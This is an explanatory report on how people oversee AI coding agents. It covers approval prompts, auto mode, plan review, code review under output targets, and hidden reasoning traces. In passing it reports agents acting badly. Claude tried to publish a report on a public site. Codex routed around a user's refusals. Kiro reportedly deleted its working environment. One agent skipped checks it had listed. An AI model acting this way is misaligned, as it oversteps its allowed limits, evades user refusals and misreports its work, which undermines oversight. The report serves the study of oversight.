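Anthropic also examined sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that allowed the company to use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

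Users chose the mode themselves, and may well have based their choice on how dangerous the work was. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode for this kind of work and checks each action by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions will involve more severe harm even where manual review works better.

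Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that severe harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions on live systems under manual approval and in 12% under auto mode. In other flagged sessions, it occurs in 1% under manual approval and 1.5% under auto mode. Manual approval is safer for both kinds of work. But if work on live systems makes up 60% of the manual sessions and 10% of the auto mode sessions, the overall rates are 6.4% for manual approval and about 2.6% for auto mode, close to the figures that Anthropic reported.

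The comparison could also understate auto mode's benefit, because people may use it for longer tasks, which offer more chances for something to go wrong. Comparing sessions on similar tasks would reduce this bias, and assigning the mode at random would remove it. The experiment with testers was artificial, but it is better evidence than the flagged sessions because the people and the classifier judged the same commands.

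### Reviewing a plan or a single action

The same users who approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions reject 39% of Claude's plans. Before the agent changes any code, a plan describes in ordinary language what it intends to do. The user makes one decision about the whole task while changing course is still easy. If people engage with plans but click through commands, designers might do better to direct a reviewer's limited attention to plans.

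Users could reject plans more often than individual actions just because a plan contains more to object to. Suppose that they object to 3% of individual actions and that each objection is independent of the others. The chance that they object to at least one of *n* actions is then 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is about 39% when *n* is 16. They would therefore reject about 39% of 16-step plans without being any more critical of each step. Plan review would still have an advantage, because users would raise the same objections in one decision instead of sixteen.

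Rejecting a plan is milder than refusing a command. In Claude Code, a user who likes most of a plan but wants a different library would choose "No, keep planning" and tell Claude what to change. Users who ask for plans may also be more careful than others, or have harder tasks.

Interviews with developers support the view that many rejections are part of a negotiation. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, twelve of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. They found four forms of oversight:

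- setting limits and standing instructions before the agent starts
- planning the task together with the agent
- watching the agent while it works
- reviewing the result afterwards

The developers put a lot of effort into planning because it saved them from correcting code later. They questioned the agent about its design, such as why it needed two classes, and sometimes wrote the central piece of code themselves to show what they wanted. They rarely watched the agent work. The researchers suggest this was because developers gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

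These are mostly objections to the software's design. A person who notices an unnecessary class won't necessarily notice a step that exposes customer data. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in single prompts but reports no equivalent test for plans, so the 39% can't be compared with the 13.6%. A fair test would put the same fault in a plan for one group and in a command for another, then count how many in each group caught it.

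A plan may also omit the action that does the damage. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent then did, and some checked the plan instead of the work. But agents improvise when something fails. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, a step nobody would have written into a plan. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

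This suggests that people should judge what the agent should do, and software should check each action against that judgment. Claude Code is already close to this, since one of the options for approving a plan also starts auto mode. A reviewer could still need to see the plan again when the agent departs from it. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. An early mistake can affect everything that follows, so reviewing a long task at checkpoints may work better than reviewing either the opening plan or every command.

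The idea is plausible but untested, and it would work only if people kept reading the plans. If an organisation required a plan for every small change, approving plans could become as automatic as approving commands. Users can also approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab normally switches between permission modes but approves the plan when one is waiting for an answer.

### Rules written in advance

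Another way to reduce prompts is to let users set permissions by category before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or publicly announcing the user's trip.

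One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Model's selection | User's own rules |
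|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach than those who approved each action, with an adjusted difference of 20.1 percentage points. The difference from the group with the model was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Some participants joined the third group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

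Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to a prompt. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without any loss, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". That choice was reasonable, because they could not know when they wrote their rules that both actions would be overreach.

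It is harder to explain why the participants who wrote rules then approved so much. They saw fewer prompts than the people who were asked to approve every action, so the number of prompts can't account for it. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, which left a more permissive group to answer the prompts that did appear. That would raise the approval rate, but it can't explain why the group as a whole blocked less. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already taken precautions, but the experiment doesn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, including those whose rules protected them least.

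Yan's definition of overreach depends on the assigned task, so some approvals may have been sensible. All 31 people in the rules group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight allowed it, and many travellers would welcome such a call. No real money or messages were at risk, and the session took about 11 minutes. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many harmful actions people would approve at home. But they do cast doubt on two popular remedies, since neither giving users their own rules nor having a model choose which actions to ask about improved protection. The model referred every overreaching action to users, who still approved almost half of them.

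For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests replacing the approval prompt with a short countdown, after which the action runs unless the user cancels it. Users would then see fewer prompts, and those would be for actions that nobody can undo. Yan also suggests that the software could propose narrower rules based on a user's repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to one recipient, and ask the user to confirm them.

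Salerno and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about systems that learn permissions from a user's past decisions. Someone who clicked "allow" twenty times may have been tired or late with a delivery, and a system that treats those clicks as a preference would permanently allow actions the user approved without paying attention. Asking the user to confirm the proposed rule helps only if they read it more carefully than the prompts that led to it.

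### What people still check by hand

People check some prompts more closely than others. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. Anthropic's customers described similar habits. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks Claude's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. Before auto mode existed, he had built his own version, which approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

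These are success stories that a vendor chose to publish, and none of them measures how many errors the remaining checks catch. The approach at least requires attention where people say they are willing to give it, but someone has to identify the sensitive work beforehand. A user who must remember to leave auto mode before touching a live system may forget on the day of a deadline. Claude Code lets users and administrators write a rule that always brings back the prompt for commands that touch such a system, so the user doesn't have to remember.

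Even a careful refusal may not block everything the user meant it to. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and he could not tell whether it still respected the limits he had set. He may have wanted to forbid the whole approach, but the prompt only let him refuse one command. Salerno and colleagues propose separate options for refusing a command and refusing an approach, so that a user could distinguish "don't read this password file" from "don't do anything that needs my password".

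Auto mode partly allows for this. If a user writes "don't push", meaning don't send changes to the shared copy of the code, the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction. But the restriction exists only as a message, so it can be lost if Claude Code removes that message when shortening a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that blocks the command in every mode.

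## Code review when companies order more output

After a programmer and a coding agent finish a change, a colleague usually reviews the pull request before it merges into the main code. The reviewer has to judge the whole change, while someone answering a permission prompt judges only one command.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists several purposes of code review: finding defects, improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes, and sharing ownership of the code. Review also assigns responsibility, since an approval puts a second name on the change. A reviewer who approves a change without reading it may let no defect through, but the team still lacks a second person who understands that part of the program. If an agent wrote the code and the programmer barely read it, the team may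 have nobody who understands it.

Coding agents make code faster to write, but a colleague still needs time to understand it. When people typed most code themselves, their writing speed limited how much arrived for review. Now a company that wants to merge more changes can let them wait longer, find more reviewers, accept quicker reviews, or let some changes skip human review, and one software company did all four within a year.

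### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. It paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools and gave researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

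*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared each developer's monthly output before and after they first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use did not change. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and rose further with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

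The company met its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Reviewers therefore had more pull requests to read and more code in each.

The total number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, partly because more developers were contributing. The number of people acting as reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each of them doubled. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

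| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewer commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before, but there were also more reviewers. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

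A silent approval doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to say. Before the order, about half of all pull requests already received only a silent approval. The records don't include how long reviewers spent reading. Still, if reviewers had examined the extra changes as closely as the old ones, they would probably have found more to comment on, especially because the changes were larger.

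AI review filled much of the gap. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review soon after the order. Late in the period, the company also began letting some changes merge after AI review and automatic approval, without a human in the loop.

This made the company look faster than its human reviewers were. He and colleagues measured the 90th percentile of the time from a developer's first work on a change to its merging. For all merged changes, this peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For changes with a commented human review, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise in output. The overall figure recovered because fewer changes went through that kind of review.

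Among changes by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and spent about 20% longer in review. So reviewers did not treat AI-written code more lightly. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label, so the loss of attention affected nearly everything the company produced.

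### What a steady revert rate can detect

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one. If thinner review had let many more bad changes through, the share of pull requests that were reverts should have risen. Developers did open more reverts than before, but the share fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise for individual developers after they started using AI. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, and the results also count against any simple claim that less human review soon leads to broken software.

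Reverts reveal only some kinds of damage, however. A change is reverted only when someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is better than patching it. This usually happens when a change breaks a payment page, but it may not when a change introduces a security hole that nobody has exploited, duplicates an existing function or adds a feature that nobody needed.

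Agents also make patches easier to write, which gives teams less reason to undo a change. The researchers estimate that at the company's April 2026 level of AI use, each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They had no records of the bugs themselves, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

Fast growth can also make the revert rate look better than it should. The company's volume grew by about 9% a month on average, so if developers undo a change six months after it merged, that revert is counted against a monthly volume about two-thirds larger than when the change merged. Most reverts probably come much sooner, so growth could hide a slow decline in quality but is unlikely to hide a sudden one.

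At least three things could explain why the share of reverts did not rise. AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or the agents may have written code with fewer obvious faults. Human comments may also never have prevented many of the faults that lead to reverts, because reviewers spent much of their effort on design and clarity. In that case the company lost little protection against breakdowns, but its developers may still have learned less about one another's code.

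Developers at another company report such a loss. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026, after interviewing 24 who had heavy review loads. Of those who answered the question, 62% agreed that reviews now felt less like mentoring and 19% disagreed. Forty-three percent agreed that review had become less useful for keeping up with the code, and 38% disagreed.

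### Amazon's outages and the senior approver

Amazon is a harder case to judge, because the company disputes much of what journalists reported. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services was interrupted for 13 hours. Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was responsible, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. They said Kiro had been working on a problem by itself and had tried to solve it by deleting and recreating the environment it was working in. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of the same reporting, adds that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people. In this case, it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended.

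Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that tracks cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It argued that the same wrong setting could have caused trouble with any developer tool or manual action.

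Both accounts could be accurate, because an agent may have taken the destructive step and a wrong setting may have allowed it to. If the setting also let the agent skip the two approvals, the incident is weak evidence about overloaded reviewers, since nobody asked them to review anything, and correct permissions would have helped more than closer attention.

Rogelberg reports in *'Proceed with caution'* (2026) that Amazon began laying off thousands of workers in late 2025 and cut another 16,000 jobs in January 2026, citing efficiency and company culture. In early March, its shopping website and app failed for some customers, and more than 22,000 users reported problems to an outage tracker. Amazon attributed the failure to "a software code deployment". The public accounts don't establish whether the layoffs left too few engineers to check the code.

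The Financial Times then reported that Amazon was preparing for a 10 March meeting about recent outages. Internal documents described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one mistake affected many systems or customers, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly planned to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

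Amazon told Rogelberg that this was a regular weekly meeting, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior sign-off. In a public statement, Amazon said the one incident involving AI tools happened because its systems let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have, a cause it called "unrelated to AI." It added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

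Two other reports suggest otherwise. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (2026), Nolan writes that CNBC and the Financial Times had both seen the internal document that named AI-assisted changes, and that, according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon may have removed an embarrassing finding or corrected a mistaken draft. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Fortune that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether", though one engineer's impression can't show how common this was.

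There isn't enough evidence to conclude that a push for AI-assisted output caused the outages. The reported remedy, requiring a senior approver, is worth examining whether or not Amazon adopted it, because it is an obvious response to weak review.

Senior engineers may know which systems depend on a piece of code, and they have the standing to refuse a change, but they have little spare time. Suppose a team has three senior engineers and nine junior or mid-level ones (all numbers here are invented). With AI, each of the nine now submits ten changes a week instead of five. If a rule required senior sign-off on every change, each senior engineer would have 30 to review a week, and five hours of reviewing would allow ten minutes for each. The rule would mostly move the queue to the people with the least spare time. If it covered only the riskiest tenth of changes, each senior engineer would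 review three a week and could spend 100 minutes on each.

Reviewers pay real attention under the narrower rule, but someone has to recognise the risky tenth. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but introduced a fault in how nearly everyone viewed their email. The team noticed only after the change had merged. An author who doesn't see such a danger won't ask a senior colleague to look for it. Teams can avoid relying on the author's judgement by listing sensitive systems beforehand, though they will miss dangers in code that isn't on the list.

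A second approval can also weaken the first, because the first reviewer and the senior engineer may each rely on the other to catch mistakes. Experienced engineers already do much of the repair work. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by the technology company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers.

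### Review records from open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their review records, so researchers can look for the same pattern outside a single company. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compared public AI projects from 224 organisations in early 2024 and in the nine months to June 2026. They counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it.

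For pull requests without detectable AI use, the review rate stayed at about 80%, but by June 2026 the number of human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level. For pull requests with signs of AI use, it had fallen to 36%. A project that tracked only whether a person had reviewed each change would have seen almost no decline.

The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024. If whole projects followed that pattern, reviewers would have written between 0% and 30% more comments than before, on nearly three times as much code. This rough estimate is similar to the result at the company that ordered twice the output, where the number of commented reviews per person held steady. Inattention may not explain all of the drop in comments per line. AI-written code may be wordier, and automated reviewers may now raise the small points that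 people used to mention.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), by Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, reports a much lower review rate. Of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for public projects, 61% received no review, and AI alone reviewed most of the rest. Many of these projects may review few pull requests from anyone, so the low rate may not mean that people were ignoring agents' work in particular.

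A fairer comparison uses only projects that received pull requests from both agents and people. In those projects, a human reviewer took part in about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on people's. Someone who writes "fix this" to an agent may have studied the code closely or only seen that a test failed, so a count of human comments can overstate how much checking people did.

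### What an AI reviewer does to the workload

An AI reviewer can comment on a code change within minutes, which should leave people with less to do. GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, introduced one called Copilot Reviewer in February 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied its use among maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code. It compared 689 maintainers who began using the tool with 1,902 who did not.

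After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, each with about 14% more review comments. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while those from automated accounts kept rising. Most of these accounts were simple bots that follow fixed rules, for example to update a software component, so the result is weak evidence about newer coding agents.

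The AI reviewer seemed to speed up some decisions. At any given moment, a pull request from a person was about 4% more likely to merge if Copilot had reviewed it, while one from a bot was about 21% less likely. Faster merging doesn't show that the code was checked better. Maintainers also chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have adopted it because they expected more work, in which case part of the extra load would have come anyway.

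Woods's law of stretched systems would predict this result, since contributors who expect a quick first review have reason to send more. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with it than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded people are the most likely to try AI.

Still, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% said that, at least half the time, they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. A reviewer has to judge which AI comments are right and also look for issues the AI missed. Under pressure, the second task is easier to skip because the interface doesn't prompt reviewers to do it.

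### Making the author do more of the work

An author who submits an agent's code without explaining or testing it leaves that work to the reviewer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience with code review, and 78% reported an increase in pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

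Many reviewers refused to do all the work themselves. Before starting a detailed review of an AI-written change, 67% required it to pass automated tests and 57% wanted a clear description. Almost two-thirds were more likely to postpone or skip a change if its description was vague and generic, and half were more likely to do so if the change was very large and the author had not divided it into parts. Only 19% applied the same conditions regardless of who or what had written the code.

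For a rewrite that passed the tests and was supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, 52% of respondents would probably have accepted a human-written version without further explanation, but only 20% would have accepted an AI-written one. The question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation, so the true gap is probably smaller.

Volunteer open-source maintainers can leave a poor pull request waiting, but employees may find that harder. Newman and colleagues found that 41% of the developers they surveyed felt pressure to review faster at least half the time. Since AI-assisted coding began, 42% said they felt this pressure more often and 13% less often. One interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another described an expectation to merge three pull requests a week. Such a target rewards authors for sending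 changes but doesn't reward reviewers for stopping them.

The survey asked developers which remedies they had used or seen, other than using AI in the review, and which two had helped most.

| Remedy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own change first, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what the change is for | 36% | 26% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
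| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before review, e.g. build without errors | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks very large changes | 18% | 11% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Meetings or messages about good review habits | 22% | 3% |

These are opinions about what helped, and Newman and colleagues warn that they do not demonstrate effectiveness. The study did not measure how many faults reviewers caught with and without each remedy. Reviewers may favour a remedy because it saves them time or annoyance, which is useful but does not mean they catch more errors. The ranking probably also favours common practices. Only 12% had used or seen training or knowledge-sharing sessions about review, yet 10% placed them among the two most helpful remedies.

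The two most popular remedies require more work from the author, which makes sense because the author knows what the change was supposed to do and can explain it once for every reviewer. But an author in a hurry can have an agent write the explanation and perform the check, so a polished description no longer proves that a person understood the code. Some reviewers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues therefore asked for evidence suited to the change, such as a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, or a plan for undoing a risky update. An agent can produce these too, but a reviewer can run the test and see the result.

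Developers had tried remedies for most of the problems with AI review, including noisy comments and missing context, but they offered none for overreliance. A better-prepared change may even encourage overreliance, because it looks safer to approve.

### Testing what developers understand

The usual records, such as approvals, comments and reverts, don't measure whether anyone understands the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this directly at companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, where AI already writes most new code. In a comprehension audit, an independent expert would select a finished piece of work, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice to explain how it works, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They couldn't use AI to produce the answers. They could divide the subject among themselves, but at least one person would have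 to understand each important part.

If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had learned what they had missed. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release software. Individuals would face no punishment, since fear of blame would encourage them to hide what they didn't know. A company under pressure to ship would therefore have a financial reason to give its staff time to read.

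The auditors would need to check only a sample of the work. If a share *f* of all work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 99% chance of finding a failure, they would need 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if one piece in twenty would. Random sampling can reveal a general loss of understanding with fairly few audits, but it can easily miss one badly understood component, so the auditors could also choose work that shows warning signs, such as a large change with few human comments.

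The proposed audits would need some of the same scarce expertise as code review, because auditors must know the field as well as the developers they examine do. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make developers read more carefully. They cite experimental evidence from 1996 that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. No company has yet piloted the audits, so no one knows whether developers would study their code throughout the year or only when an audit is coming.

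## What coding and chat tools show of their own work

Code review and comprehension audits start after the code is written. Someone watching an agent work can step in earlier, but only if the tool displays something that reveals a mistake. What the tool displays matters more now that auto mode has moved many users from approving actions to watching them.

Coding and chat tools can display a log of actions, a reasoning trace, and a summary of either. The log lists what the software did, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran. The reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

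| What the user sees | What it can help them catch | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Log of actions | The agent opens the wrong file or runs an unexpected command | Why the agent did it |
| Summary | The work is heading in the wrong general direction | Details, doubts and changes of mind |
| Reasoning trace | The model misreads an instruction, assumes something false or drops part of its plan | Influences on the answer that the model didn't write down |

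The log is the most dependable record of the three. When an agent opens a file, ordinary software carries out the request and can record the file's name, whatever the model writes about it. The trace and the summary are both text from a model, so either can be wrong about what happened.

### "Read 3 files"

In early 2026, Claude Code stopped naming the files it read in its default view and instead showed lines such as "Read 3 files". Users complained in bug reports and on forums, according to the software company Tessl. An unofficial patch, *Show File in Collapsed Read*, restored the names using data that the display code already received. The GitHub request to restore them had drawn 184 reactions when the patch's author wrote about it.

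Many of the developers who objected wanted to catch mistakes early. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, discussed the change with them on the forum Hacker News. One commenter, a chief technology officer, explained that files with "payment" in their names might belong to different parts of a business. The commenter checked for the first few seconds that Claude was reading the right ones, then moved on to another task. Another developer had often used the file names to tell when to interrupt Claude and give it more context, which saved thousands of tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

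A count can also hide a security problem, since "Read 3 files" looks the same whether or not one of the files contains passwords. A retired engineer in the discussion wanted to monitor access to critical directories. Anyone who reviews a session later to find where the agent picked up a wrong idea also needs the file names.

The change was worse for a screen-reader user in the same discussion, the chief technology officer of an accessibility company. Sighted people can skip text they don't need, but a screen reader speaks every line in order. The old display, which showed file names and little else, had suited this user well. Now they had to choose between "no information" and "all information", because the detailed view also included the agent's reasoning and the contents of files.

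Cherny defended the new display by arguing that the old one no longer fitted how people used the product. An early version of Claude Code could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong. By February 2026 it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days. Users told the team that the output was overwhelming. Claude Code runs in a terminal, a text window with little space and only one size of type. The team therefore chose to show the most relevant information first and let users open the rest. Anthropic's staff tried the new display for more than a month, and Cherny said that most users preferred it.

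This is a reasonable argument for shortening a long log, but it doesn't explain why the log should be reduced to a count of files. Several commenters asked what they were supposed to do with that number, and one suggested that a spinning icon would be just as informative. Cherny replied that the team wanted users to have some understanding of what the model was doing, so it didn't want to hide everything. He expected to hide more as models improved and people trusted them more.

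The team partly reversed the change. It changed the existing "verbose" mode to list file paths without the agent's reasoning, and moved the remaining detail behind a keyboard shortcut. The default view kept the counts. Some users didn't realise that verbose mode had changed, and Cherny agreed that the team should probably have renamed it. Claude Code now has a screen reader mode, according to Anthropic's documentation.

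A January 2026 bug report from a user of the rival tool Cursor, *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, describes a similar loss. A reply on the company's forum confirmed that the filename disappeared once the agent had finished reading a file. Cursor apparently dropped this detail by accident, in the same winter that the other product apparently removed it on purpose.

### Thinking summaries

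Claude Code reduced its display of reasoning in stages. It first hid the text behind a line that users could expand with a keyboard shortcut. Then, in notes on releases from 30 March to 3 April 2026, Anthropic announced that thinking summaries were off by default in interactive sessions. According to *UI & Display*, a third-party copy of the settings guide, a collapsed stub remains. Users can restore the summaries by changing a setting.

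In a Hacker News post that April, Cherny said the summaries were left out because most people didn't look at the thinking and because omitting them reduced delay. He stressed that the model reasoned as before.

Several users replied that they did read the reasoning. One often realised while reading it that their instructions had left something out. Another mostly read it after a failure, to understand what had gone wrong before trying again. A third had written software that scanned the reasoning for certain words. When Claude called a fix "pragmatic", a word this user had learned to distrust, the software interrupted it with an instruction to find the correct fix. In the February discussion, a developer described seeing Claude list several things it needed to examine and then not examine them. That gap would have been harder to spot from a list of files or the finished code.

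But reading the thinking can also mislead. One user had often seen Claude write confused, irrelevant reasoning and then do the right thing. Interrupting at that point would have stopped work that was going well.

Customers were still uneasy after the change. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, describes customers at London workshops who felt pushed out of the programming process. Some pointed out that the newest versions of Claude Code no longer showed the agent's reasoning as it worked.

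### Why companies hide the full trace

Even with the setting on, Claude Code users see only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI had already made the same choice in September 2024, when it released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Its stated reasons were user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the hidden text.

The monitoring argument is less obvious than the other two. A company that shows traces to the public has a reason to train them to look polite and safe. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) explains that penalising what a model writes in its trace can teach it to hide a bad intention without changing its behaviour. Keeping the trace private may therefore help the company's own monitors, but it doesn't help users, who have to rely on the company to do the monitoring. Traces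 also sometimes contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its final answer.

In May 2025, Google stopped showing the raw thoughts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model, and showed summaries instead. VentureBeat reported that developers who had used the raw thoughts to find faults called the change a "massive regression", and that one described having to guess why the model had failed. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic". He said that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app and that hiding them there made the display cleaner. He also accepted that some developers needed the raw thoughts and said Google could explore bringing them back for those developers.

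Competitive advantage mostly concerns distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A trace gives the rival model more to imitate than a final answer does, because it includes intermediate steps such as how the stronger model broke up the problem, checked a calculation and abandoned a failed approach. A competitor with an ordinary account could collect thousands of such examples for the price of using the product. A company that shows full traces could therefore help others build a cheaper substitute for its own model. Employees whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in 2019 had the same worry about explanations in general, but traces make it more acute because a competitor can train on them directly.

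One Hacker News commenter asked why companies would fear distillation if traces don't faithfully describe how a model reaches its answers. A trace can be useful for training even if it doesn't accurately explain the model's reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, and his co-authors point to experiments in which models trained on false traces paired with correct results learned to solve problems about as well as models trained on carefully chosen traces.

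Sources disagree about whether Anthropic gives developers its models' raw reasoning traces. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists a setting that returns them. But *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programming interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stopped returning readable raw traces by July 2026. This second account is probably more reliable, because the researchers tested the interfaces directly.

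| Product or company | Reasoning that users or developers can normally read |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | None by default, a summary if the user changes a setting |
| Anthropic's programming interface | A summary or nothing |
| OpenAI | A summary |
| Google | A summary, though *Beyond Training* reports full thinking in one developer console |
| Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 | The full trace |

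Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't keep the traces secret. Companies with closed models can still share theirs selectively. Davies and Bearman cite a risk assessment in which developers shared raw traces with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, under agreed terms. They recommend giving such access to qualified outsiders, including governments and accredited researchers. That would let outsiders check the companies' claims about their models, but it wouldn't help a programmer who wants to know why an agent is rewriting the wrong module.

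Secrecy also helps explain the delay that Cherny wanted to avoid. A model takes time to write the summary, whereas the trace already exists. One user asked to see the actual thinking for this reason. Because Anthropic isn't willing to show the trace, users have to choose between waiting for a summary and seeing no reasoning.

### What a summary can lose

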